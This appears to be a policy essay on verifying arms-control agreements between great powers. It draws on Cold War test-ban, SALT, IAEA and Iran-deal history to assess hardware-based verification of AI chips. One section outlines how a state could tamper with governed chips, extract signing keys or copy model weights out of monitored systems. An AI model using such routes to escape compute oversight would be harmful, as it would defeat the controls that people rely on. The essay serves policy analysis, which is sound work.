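# Detecting a Great Power's Cheating When It Cannot Be Punished: Arms Control and AI Chips

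## What detection can do when nobody can punish the cheat

In arms control, rival states agree to limit weapons or activities that lead to weapons. Each side accepts a limit because the other does too, and each wants to know whether the other is complying. Verification means collecting and judging evidence of compliance. This evidence can come from satellites, inspectors, seismometers or spies and, in recent proposals for AI, from the chips that run AI models.

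When inspectors catch a great power violating an agreement, usually no authority can punish it, however good the evidence. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its resolutions. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution that deplored its own invasion of Ukraine. The veto can also block enforcement of court judgments. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the judgment that Nicaragua had won against it at the International Court of Justice.

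States can impose sanctions without the Council, but a large economy can retaliate. China answered American tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Washington was still working in September 2026 to bring shipments back to an appropriate level. The remaining option is force, but a government that bombs a nuclear power's data centre risks a nuclear response.

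### Four uses of an alarm

Detecting a violation can still be useful when nobody can punish the cheat, because punishment is only one of four things a state can do with the evidence.

Punishment here means a cost, such as sanctions or force, that others impose on the violator beyond the loss of the other side's restraint. Sabotage aims to stop the violation directly. The Stuxnet malware, for example, wrecked centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant around 2010. Sabotage requires access to the target but no vote, and a nuclear-armed victim may treat it as an attack. Defensive preparation limits the harm from a violation without stopping it, for instance by securing computer networks or dispersing military forces. Response in kind means resuming the same activity as the violator, with no added penalty. If two states have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size and one secretly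 does so, the other starts training such models too.

A state that detects cheating can respond in kind without anyone's permission. It uses its own engineers, chips and electricity on its own territory, and no veto or trade threat can take away the abilities it had before it signed the agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling based a Cold War case for inspection on the warning that makes this kind of response possible.

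A game theorist would count the end of the rival's restraint as a loss to the cheat, even though nobody has imposed a penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each side. A state that cheats while its rival holds back gets 5 points a month, and the rival gets 0. Once the rival responds and both race, each gets 1. Compared with keeping the agreement, the cheat gains 2 points a month until the rival responds and loses 2 points a month afterwards. Over two years, it comes out ahead only if the rival takes more than twelve months to respond.

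Based on the same numbers, a violator seems to have reason to believe the threat, because its rival gains by carrying it out. A rival that drops its own restraint goes from 0 points to 1. Sanctions, by contrast, hurt the country that imposes them, so a violator can hope that its rival will back down.

This depends on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that both states prefer mutual restraint to an open race, but a government that is confident of winning the race gives up little by restarting it. The second is that the cheat's lead is reversible. If it becomes permanent, a later response no longer brings the cheat down to 1 point, and the sum above no longer applies.

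Responding in kind has a further drawback when the agreement exists to make a dangerous technology safer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study for the British research agency ARIA, consider AI agreements meant to prevent catastrophic misuse and loss of human control over AI systems. If one side breaks such an agreement and the other abandons it in reply, both lose the reduction in risk, and the cheat also faces a competitor that is no longer restrained. The response protects the honest state's position relative to its rival but does not reduce the danger. If the activity is dangerous enough, the honest state might do better to stay behind than to join in, and a violator that knows this may doubt that the response will come.

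### What a governed chip is

Developers train an AI model by running a long calculation that adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, to fit data. They run it on specialised processors, called AI chips, linked together in data centres, and they use similar chips to operate the finished model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months. Activity on that scale is hard to carry out without hardware that somebody could count. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

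A governed chip is an AI chip with hardware or software that reports on or limits its use under an agreement. Its location is the simplest thing to report. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time its response. Since no signal travels faster than light, each delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server. The scheme depends on protecting the secret key that the chip uses to sign its responses, because an attacker who extracts the key can have a different machine respond from the approved location.

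A chip could also keep a record of its work. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the register is accurate, the owner can show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Other designs would block the forbidden work. Chips could be built so that they cannot train a model above a set amount of computation unless the model has passed safety checks, or so that they stop working without a current licence. Designers could also restrict the traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. That connection can carry text to and from users, but it is too slow for the data that such groups of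 chips must exchange to train a model together.

One family of proposals, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees ("FlexHEGs"), would place a secure processor beside the AI chip to do the reporting or blocking. An enclosure around the hardware would destroy or disable the chip if it detected an intrusion.

A state that discovers cheating can abandon its own restraint at once under a verification-only agreement, in which chips report on their use but do not block forbidden use. Aarne and Petrie point out that under a chip-enforced agreement, in which the chips block forbidden use, the state may first have to work out how to disable the restrictions on its own chips, while the cheat has already done so in secret. Blocking is also technically limited, because whether a computation is harmful often depends on what somebody does with the result, which a chip cannot observe.

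### What tampering would be for

Tampering means altering or diverting a governed chip so that it escapes its limits or reports falsely. Aarne and Petrie list three routes: corrupting the manufacturing process, moving chips to a secret data centre and altering them there, or altering them in place at a data centre inspectors know about. They also distinguish three aims, which require very different numbers of chips.

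To carry out large forbidden training runs, a state has to compromise many chips and, on the scale Baker and colleagues describe, keep them compromised for months. That gives a rival many compromised chips to look for and some time to find them.

Forbidden use of existing models takes fewer altered chips. A state might run a model for a purpose the agreement rules out, or train it further to add a prohibited skill. A few altered chips are enough for some violations, although large-scale violations would need more.

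A state may need to alter only one chip to copy a powerful model's weights out of the governed system. It can then run the model on unmonitored hardware, and restoring the altered chip would not bring the copy back. An inspection system that is good at noticing thousands of missing or misreporting chips could therefore work well against secret training and still miss an extraction.

### What exists at the end of 2026

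By the end of November 2026 the United States and China had announced no agreement to limit AI chips or to inspect each other's, though they had made narrower commitments on AI. ABC News reported that in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chips remained in dispute, according to Ng's report from the summit, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

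American policy on chips is one-sided. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit, including access through computing power rented in other countries. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described it in mid-November as one of three chip-security bills that might go into the annual defence act. The version that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

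Even if it passed, such a law would be a condition of sale and would cover only chips from American suppliers. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own chip industry. An agreement between the two powers would have to cover Chinese-made chips as well.

The technology is at an early stage. Some security features that could serve as building blocks are already common in commercial chips, but Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many verification technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work adds that the security of current chips is not designed to keep a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's key. A great power is such an attacker. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers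 could design and test one version of the FlexHEG idea in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most of the other methods to need years of research.

### The timing test

Whether response in kind protects anyone comes down to dates, and three intervals matter. The detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to the moment the rival has usable evidence of it. The response delay is the time from usable evidence to an effective response, including the political decision. The response window is the time from the start of the violation to the point after which responding no longer restores the rival's position. The alarm comes early enough if

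**detection delay + response delay < response window**

Suppose a state starts tampering with its chips and needs 10 months to gain its advantage, after which a response would come too late. Its rival needs 2 months to decide on a response and 3 months to carry it out, a response delay of 5 months. If the rival has usable evidence at month 4, its response takes effect at month 9, with a month to spare. If the evidence arrives at month 6, the response takes effect at month 11, which is too late even though the rival caught the violation four months before the cheat had finished. The evidence has to arrive before month 5 to be useful for a response in kind.

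Detection delay lasts until the evidence is usable, meaning that the government will act on it. If an intelligence service hears a rumour at month 2 but the government will not act until inspectors confirm it at month 6, the delay is six months. Demanding stronger proof protects an honest state from a false alarm, but it uses up time that the rival may not have.

A rival can also pass the test by responding faster. If it had kept chips and staff ready, and so could act in 1 month instead of 3, its response would be in effect at month 9 even if the evidence came at month 6. A faster cheat makes the test harder to pass. If the cheat needed only 6 months, a rival that needs 3 months to act would have to discover the tampering within the first month. The 10-month window in this example is invented. For AI, estimates of the real window come from formal models and measured trends.

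The test is harder to apply to the extraction of a model. Copying the model might take an afternoon, but the state gains its advantage by using the model afterwards. Detection can therefore still help until that use has given the state a lead its rival can no longer undo.

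## The Cold War argument for warning, and how it became a treaty standard

Around 1960, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban, American strategists worked out most of the reasoning behind the timing test. Thomas Schelling explained how the prospect of a rival's response can hold an agreement together. Lawrence Finkelstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained what the response was supposed to achieve. Fred Iklé, writing for the RAND Corporation, doubted that such a response would come.

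In May 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held a closed conference on drafts for *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of its journal *Daedalus*. The participants included Iklé, Harold Brown and Paul Nitze. Brown and Nitze later applied the argument to treaties as senior officials.

### Restraint for restraint

*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), an essay reprinted from that 1960 issue, argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could limit their weapons even though they distrusted each other. The best example was nuclear testing, which both countries had stopped without a treaty or the right to inspect each other. Schelling thought that each was holding back partly because the other was, and would probably resume if the other did. The main sanction behind an arms control agreement is therefore "the expectation that each will abstain only if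 the other does", and each side can respond in kind without a court.

Schelling expected simple limits to last longest. If each side chose for itself which sizes of bomb to stop testing, and at what altitudes, ambiguous behaviour would gradually weaken the restraint. A halt to all testing was more durable. It also saves time after a violation, because a government that detects an explosion does not have to argue about whether it was permitted.

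The essay also touches on how much a side could gain by cheating. Schelling noted how calmly Americans had reacted to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, and attributed this to a feeling that existing arsenals gave ample security. With so many weapons on both sides, getting a new one a year or two earlier could not quite upset the balance. The same amount of cheating would matter more in a world with few weapons. In the terms of the timing test, larger arsenals give a longer response window.

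Reliable information can also keep both sides from building missiles that neither needs. Suppose, Schelling wrote, that each side feels safe as long as its enemy has fewer than twice as many missiles. A country with 100 missiles that knows its rival has 150 can stop building. If it knows only that the rival might have 250, it has to build more, and the rival may then build more in reply.

Schelling's essay identifies the sanction and remarks on how slowly the balance shifts, but it leaves others to connect the two and argue that catching a violation early gives the victim time to respond. Where the essay has inspectors reaching a site within hours, their job is to settle a false alarm before one side launches an attack.

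Schelling later wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) with Morton Halperin. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a University of Maryland study, the two formulated what became the classical Cold War logic of arms control. Adversaries could use treaties and looser cooperation to make war less likely, limit the damage if it came and spend less on preparing for it. Those aims explain why a state would want to keep an agreement and why it loses something by abandoning one in response to cheating, but they don't determine how early the state must be warned of cheating.

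Halperin came closer to that question in a paper on the test ban that he wrote with Donald Brennan, the guest editor of the *Daedalus* issue. They wrote that inspection could have three purposes: detecting violations, deterring them and guaranteeing security. Only a system meant to guarantee security has to be judged by what the victim can still do when it learns of a violation.

### What the victim's response is for

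Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms Inspection*, set out the argument for warning more fully. Finkelstein's text is about power, although the editors' preface describes detection in legal-sounding terms, as giving the victim "an opportunity to seek redress". Finkelstein argued that no international authority could coerce the United States or the Soviet Union, so any useful analysis had to assume self-help, in which the injured states and their allies would choose a response and carry it out themselves. Finkelstein added that a world able to agree on a force strong enough to discipline a superpower would already have solved most of the enforcement problem.

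Under self-help, an inspection system mainly serves the few governments whose continued cooperation the agreement depends on. Those governments need convincing evidence, but it makes little difference whether it comes from inspectors or spies. Finkelstein expected that a government whose own evidence convinced it of a serious violation would act, even if the official inspectors had proved nothing.

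Finkelstein called punishment probably the least important and least convincing reason for responding to a violation. One better reason is deterrence, since a violator that expects effective countermeasures has less to gain. The other is that the victim needs to correct the resulting imbalance and neutralise the threat.

A government can respond to a breach in many ways. It can publicly ignore a trivial one while quietly offsetting it and letting the violator know that it has gained nothing. It can also negotiate. If the breach threatens the military balance, the government can break the same limit itself or do something the treaty allows, such as stepping up research on missile defence. More drastically, it can renounce the agreement or, at the extreme, attack. Response in kind falls between these extremes and is more credible than a nuclear strike.

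Disarming in small steps also partly makes up for slow detection, because it limits how far a country falls behind before it discovers that its rival is cheating. In 1962 the United States proposed cutting major weapons by 30 per cent over three years, with a third of the cut each year. Finkelstein pointed out that in any one year, a country would risk a disadvantage of less than 10 per cent if its rival failed to make its cuts. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and only one side complies. After a year, the complying side has 900 missiles against 1,000, and if it discovers the cheating then, it can stop. If it discovers nothing for three years, it has 700 against 1,000.

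Finkelstein compared choosing an inspection system to choosing a net. A wide mesh catches only violations big enough to overturn the strategic balance, while a fine mesh catches nearly all violations. The fine mesh is safer, but it requires inspectors to go nearly everywhere, which the Soviet government was especially unlikely to allow. A wide mesh might be enough in the early stages of disarmament. Later, with few weapons left, a small hidden stock would matter more, so the mesh would have to be finer.

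### The argument step by step

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. No outside authority can force a great power to keep an agreement, so each party has to protect itself.
2. Each party holds back only for as long as it believes the other is doing so.
3. A party that discovers cheating can drop its own restraint or take some other countermeasure.
4. The countermeasure repairs its position, provided it takes effect in time.
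5. Verification is therefore good enough if it reveals dangerous cheating while there is still time for the countermeasure to work.

Finkelstein argued for the need to protect oneself and for countermeasures, and Schelling argued for conditional restraint. Officials made the conclusion explicit when they had to defend treaties. It holds only if three further conditions are met, which the Cold War writers did not always state.

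The response has to be available. A country that has closed its test site and lost its weapons designers to other jobs cannot resume testing the day after an alarm. It also cannot respond in kind if it no longer wants the weapon.

The victim's response also has to restore the balance, and copying the violation may not do that. If one state secretly builds a defence that stops most incoming missiles, a victim that starts building the same defence is still exposed until it finishes. Building missiles designed to get past the defence might restore the victim's security sooner.

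Finally, the violation must not bring a decisive advantage before the response takes effect. Finkelstein conceded in a footnote that this condition could fail. If one party had secretly deployed a missile defence good enough to overturn the balance of deterrence, reliably detecting it would do the others little good because they would be too late to respond.

Schelling's confidence that a year or two would not matter depended on the nuclear weapons both sides already had. Each could still retaliate while it worked to catch up. When the parties to an agreement have no such reserve, the argument for warning needs some other reason to think that a head start can be reversed.

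### Iklé's four reactions

Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND memorandum, that the risk of being caught would not deter a violator unless it also feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He examined four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further. In January 1961 he made the case to a wider public in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001) reexamined that article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

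Iklé expected little from world opinion. People forget quickly, and he doubted that their anger would lead to political or military changes that hurt the violator before they forgot.

Political and economic reactions might do more, but mainly against a cautious violator, since an adventurous one would put up with them. The injured country might also value its long-term policies more than answering a past violation. If it was negotiating a wider settlement, for instance, a confrontation could prevent an agreement. International organisations could help sustain the will to act, though a clever violator could exploit their weaknesses. Iklé did not think such sanctions would last without military backing.

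The third reaction, military restoration, is the closest to a response in kind. Iklé thought it a weak deterrent because the violator risks so little, and he summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The violator wins if nobody catches it or if the victim cannot respond. If the victim does respond, the violator is back where it would have been without an agreement.

This seems to contradict the sum in the previous section, where the end of mutual restraint was a real loss to the cheat, because the two calculations compare cheating with different alternatives. In the same invented scoring, each side gets 3 points a month under mutual restraint and 1 in an open race, while an unanswered cheat gets 5. If the rival responds after six months, the cheat collects 30 points before the response and 18 in the following year and a half, or 48 over two years. It would have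 had 72 by keeping the agreement and 24 without any agreement.

A government that values the agreement loses 24 points by cheating, so the prospect of restoration can deter it. A government that signed in order to cheat, or that expected the agreement to collapse anyway, compares 48 with 24 and gains by cheating. To deter that government, the response has to leave it worse off than an ordinary arms race would. With these numbers, the government would have to lose at least a third of a point every month after the response began.

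Iklé therefore turned to measures beyond restoration. He argued that a proven violation should change how the victim sees the violator, end the victim's reliance on negotiated restraint and lead it to build up its forces beyond their old level. A violator would then have to take a long-term loss into account. The difficulty was that the victim would have to make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and accepting sharper military competition.

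Iklé gave several reasons to expect hesitation. The victim would immediately bear the burdens of responding. The public would want evidence that looked authoritative and impartial, and might not get it. Citizens who feared nuclear war would oppose military measures because these might make war more likely. The violator could exploit all of these doubts while continuing to cheat. In the timing test, all of this adds to the response delay, which has no upper limit if the government never decides.

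### How well the objection holds

The best reply to Iklé is that restoration can protect a state well even if it deters cheating poorly. A state that regains its position avoids the worst result of trusting its rival, whether or not the rival regrets cheating. Finkelstein, who cited Iklé's article, made restoration central to the case for inspection.

Responding in kind also avoids some of the obstacles that Iklé described, because it doesn't require a coalition or lasting public anger abroad. A government is also more likely to act when its own security is at stake than when it is defending a principle. It may well overlook a small breach for the sake of a wider policy, but a breach that threatens its ability to defend itself also threatens that policy.

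The reply does not solve the problem of time. A government that is certain to respond eventually may still spend a year establishing the facts, consulting allies and persuading its legislature, which is too long if the response window is ten months. Iklé is still right that the political part of the response delay may be far longer than the months that engineers need.

Roberts, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, found that the problem had hardly changed since 1961, though the setting had changed fundamentally. Iklé had been thinking almost entirely of a nuclear test ban. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with standing commissions to handle disputes, and governments had learned more about when sanctions work. Even so, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime.

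Most of the failures that worried Roberts concerned Iraq and North Korea, where the Security Council's permanent members could not agree on making the country comply. These failures differ in kind from the one that matters between great powers. A state can restore its own position without making the violator comply, so the poor record on compliance is strong evidence that punishment is unreliable but weaker evidence about response in kind.

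Roberts identified one case where responding in kind fails outright. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally in 1969 and saw little value in regaining them, so it would not answer Russian violations of the treaty banning them by rebuilding its own arsenal. It preferred to rely on other means of deterrence. A state cannot credibly threaten to rebuild a weapon it does not want, so early warning of cheating is useful only if it gives time for another response, such as protective equipment and vaccines.

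Convincing people with evidence had also become harder. Iklé wanted proof that would impress the public. Roberts wrote that US allies often did not believe the United States, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxic "Yellow Rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. At home, one camp treated any violation as proof that arms control was a delusion, and another dismissed accusations as attempts to wreck it, a kind of dispute that can long delay the use of even clear evidence.

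### From "adequate" to "effective" verification

Officials needed a verification standard they could defend in the Senate. They could not achieve perfect verification, and critics could reject any treaty by describing a violation that nobody would notice. It was easier to defend a treaty by whether it would give enough warning of cheating.

Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, made the argument for warning in 1979 when he defended SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. He told senators that verification was adequate if the United States could identify evasion large enough to pose a significant risk in time to mount a sufficient response. The treaty relied on satellites and other remote sensors for verification. Its negotiators counted missile launchers, which satellites could see, and not the warheads stored or mounted out of sight.

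The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification instead and gave more weight to on-site inspections. Paul Nitze, one of its senior arms control advisers, defined the term in 1988, while the Senate was considering the treaty to eliminate intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under his definition, quoted in The New Atlantis (2010), the United States had to be able to discover any militarily significant cheating early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

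Both definitions combine the size of a violation, when it is detected and the response to it, and neither requires punishment. Nitze's is stricter about the result, because a response could be sufficient for American security and still leave the violator with some gain. In practice, the administrations differed mostly over which violations they considered significant.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, had traced the quarrel to military doctrine in its 1985 study *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*. People who spoke of "adequate" verification mostly believed that small changes between two very large arsenals had no military importance, so they could tolerate some undetected cheating. Those who spoke of "effective" verification saw value in even a marginal lead, or in appearing to have one, and could tolerate much less. Seemingly technical arguments about what satellites could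 see were often about how many missiles would make a military difference.

A standard that depends on judgement is easy to bend, and a government that does not want a treaty can always ask for more warning than anyone can provide. SIPRI noted that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements, while the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence. Another chapter of the study, SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the first SALT talks. President Nixon had told the delegation to insist on on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept this condition.

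SIPRI still concluded that detecting militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response was the only workable standard. The alternative is to treat an agreement like a commercial contract, in which every breach counts equally, and SIPRI did not expect such a system to survive the political tension it would create. The experience of the 1970s and 1980s supports at least its criticism of the alternative, since turning every ambiguity into an accusation makes the important ones harder to pick out.

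### What makes a violation militarily significant

A militarily significant violation is large enough to change what a state could do in a war or a crisis. The same number of weapons can be trivial or decisive, depending on the setting. Fifty hidden missiles add 5 per cent to a force of 1,000, but they double a state's force if both sides have agreed to keep only 50.

Schelling and Finkelstein both concluded that cheating matters more as arsenals shrink. SIPRI, however, found no necessary link between the number of weapons left and the amount of verification required. It argued that rivals would disarm only if they had become less suspicious, and that they might then ask for less checking. That could be true of friendly governments, but it does not help two states that sign an agreement while still expecting each other to cheat. The calculation about the fifty missiles still applies to them.

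The significance of a violation also depends on how soon it gives the cheating state an advantage. If a state needs three years to turn a forbidden component into a working force, its rival can find out in the second year and still have time to respond. If the forbidden item is a finished weapon, the advantage begins on the day the state deploys it. An inspector who knows only how many items are missing therefore cannot judge how urgent the matter is.

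James Baker, secretary of state under the first President Bush, saw that a cautious violator could get around Nitze's definition by committing many small breaches, none of them significant alone. During the negotiations on START, the treaty that later cut long-range nuclear forces, Baker added that effective verification must also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. The New Atlantis calls the combined test the "Nitze-Baker standard" and describes it as the closest thing to an official standard.

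Baker's addition gives a rival more time to respond. A state that exceeds its limit by two missiles a month has gained only two when the first evidence appears, but 24 after a year. A rival that notices the pattern in the third month can start responding well before the total becomes dangerous. Watching for patterns also gives the rival more chances to be wrong, because much of what it sees will be states stretching ambiguous rules. SIPRI judged that verification does little to deter such stretching, though it does deter large secret violations.

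### Timely warning in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are inspections meant to show that countries without nuclear weapons are not using civilian material to make them. Officials could quantify warning in this case because a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium or enriched uranium, and the steps for producing it are well understood.

Albert Wohlstetter, another participant in the 1960 conference, pressed the point in the 1970s. He objected that a country could accumulate separated plutonium for its power industry, within the rules, until it was only a short step from a bomb. Inspectors might then detect the first violation immediately and still give almost no useful warning, because most of the time to respond would have passed before anyone broke a rule. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) collects his writings and those of the historian Roberta Wohlstetter.

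Congress wrote a version of this concern into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. When another country asks to extract plutonium from fuel that the United States supplied, the act requires American officials to judge whether approval would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. Their foremost consideration must be whether the United States would get timely warning of a diversion, well before the country could turn the material into a nuclear explosive. Even a quick warning is therefore not timely if the country could build a bomb sooner.

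The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, uses two sets of figures. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make one bomb. It is more than a finished weapon contains because it allows for losses in manufacture. The agency's figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms, while the Nagasaki bomb held about 6. A "timeliness goal" is the maximum time the agency aims to take to detect the diversion of a significant quantity. These goals roughly follow the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon.

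| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
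| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

By these figures, inspectors could meet their goal for "timely" detection and still discover a diversion too late for anyone to prevent a bomb. A state that diverts plutonium metal might shape it into weapon parts within ten days, while the goal allows inspectors a month to notice. The goal for spent fuel is closer to the time a state would need, because the state first has to extract the plutonium chemically, but even there the goal equals the longest estimate and leaves no time for a response. The agency's goals are targets for inspectors and do not guarantee the warning that the American law describes.

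### Iran's one-year breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took a more direct approach by lengthening the time Iran would need to build a weapon. In this debate, breakout time means how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. The Obama administration estimated that breakout time was two to three months before the agreement, and aimed to keep it at a year or more for at least a decade.

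The estimate comes from dividing the enrichment work needed by the amount Iran's permitted centrifuges could do in a year. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, it takes roughly 5,000 units to produce weapons-grade uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agreement limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type, each of which does a little under one unit a year. At 0.9 units each, they would do about 4,550 units a year, so 5,000 units would take 1.1 years, or about 13 months.

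Starting with partly enriched uranium would shorten the time, so the agreement also limited Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. Reinstalling centrifuges from storage would shorten it too, while rearranging the machines for higher enrichment would add to it. The negotiators could discuss each of these effects separately and trade one limit for another. If Iran wanted twice as many centrifuges, they all knew that this would roughly halve the time.

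The year covered only the time needed to produce the uranium. Iran would still have had to build a working device, which would have taken more time, but that work needs much smaller buildings and is harder to find. The calculation also assumed that Iran would use its known plants. Iran could have started enriching uranium at a secret plant without being noticed, so the agreement also had inspectors monitor uranium mines and centrifuge production.

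### Why the time to a weapon has to be known

Nobody can say whether an alarm is early without an estimate of the response window. If a government needs six months to respond and the window might be anywhere from four months to twelve, it cannot rely on response in kind, because with a four-month window it would be too late even if it learned of the violation on the first day. The parties would have to lengthen the window, as the Iran agreement did, or prepare their response in advance, since better inspection would not solve the problem.

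The estimate is possible for nuclear material for three reasons. A state cannot build a bomb without enough material, so there is a clear endpoint. Inspectors can count the machines and material that determine how quickly a state could reach it. That speed is also fairly stable, because a centrifuge of a known type does about as much work this year as last. Improved centrifuges shorten the time, so the Iran agreement restricted those too.

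Schelling and Finkelstein warned that technology can overturn such calculations. Schelling noted that by the time negotiators have agreed on exactly what to ban, new evidence may have undermined the reason for banning it. Finkelstein expected methods of detection and evasion to keep overtaking each other, and thought that items with little strategic importance when an agreement was signed could become important later. A fixed deadline for detecting a violation stops being safe if the activity it covers speeds up.

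The nuclear standard also needs adjusting before it can apply to two great powers. Safeguards and the Iran agreement were meant to keep a country from getting its first bomb, and stronger states were likely to respond to cheating with sanctions, diplomacy or an air strike. When two rivals already have the technology, the relevant time is how long the cheat needs to build a lead the other cannot undo, which depends on how fast both sides can move. An estimate for AI would need to measure both speeds, and there may be nothing to count as easily as centrifuges.

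## Nuclear tests and treaty data: cases where the rival responded within months

The United States has twice responded to Moscow's departure from a nuclear commitment by dropping its own matching restraint. In September 1961 it resumed nuclear testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did. In 2023 it stopped sending Russia data about its nuclear forces after Russia had stopped sending its own. Parts of both responses were quick, but these are easy cases because Moscow announced each departure, so nobody had to detect it.

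### A moratorium without a treaty

The halt in testing that Schelling admired rested on public statements. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would begin, and perhaps to renew the suspension each year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to the talks but not to the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September and stopped on 3 November. Neither country tested again for 34 months.

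The pledges became looser over time. The United States declared that its moratorium would end on 31 December 1959 and promised only to give notice before resuming tests. A few days later, Khrushchev promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union later cited the French tests when it resumed its own.

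Restraint weakened one country's ability to test more than the other's. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history by a scientist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory's tests, describes how the United States disbanded the organisation that ran its Pacific tests and dismantled most of the site. The Nevada site fared better, largely by luck, because contractors had kept digging tunnels and shafts there for other programmes, including research on detecting underground explosions, and this kept experienced people employed.

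In the summer of 1961, US officials were worried about secret Soviet nuclear tests. President Kennedy appointed a panel of scientists under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, which reported in early August that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, but that there was no evidence either way. The panel saw no urgent technical need for the United States to resume testing. Kennedy decided to prepare for underground tests without yet holding any. At the end of August, officials had still not authorised new vertical shafts, because the public might notice the drilling, and were only planning to buy the special cable that the tests required.

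### Two weeks to a small test, eight months to a large series

On 28 August the Soviet government warned aircraft away from an area of Siberia. On the night of 30–31 August it announced on the radio that it would resume testing, and on 1 September it exploded a bomb in the atmosphere. Nobody had to interpret faint seismic signals, as experts must with the test that the United States accuses China of carrying out in 2020.

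Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied on 3 September by offering a ban on tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could monitor without inspectors. The Soviet Union tested again on each of the next two days. On 5 September Kennedy ordered American tests to resume "in the laboratory and underground, with no fallout" (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961). The first took place in Nevada on 15 September.

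That test was mainly a political signal. General Austin Betts, who ran the military side of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the weapons laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than the measurements. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, noted that foreigners might learn of such small explosions only from American announcements, and asked for one that observers could feel beyond the test site. The commission's general manager warned that rushing would cause trouble later, partly because the first shots would use up the stock of cable. Supplies were tight. In early September, a crew urgently needed 10,000 feet of cable to replace a line that a blade had cut that morning.

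The United States could start testing quickly in Nevada, but only at low yields because of fallout, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online history of nuclear weapons. Larger devices had to be tested overseas. On 4 September the commission's general manager estimated that preparing those tests would take at least three months. It took almost eight, and Kennedy authorised the atmospheric series on 24 April 1962, after the military had assembled a new task force, obtained the use of Christmas Island in the Pacific and shipped equipment there.

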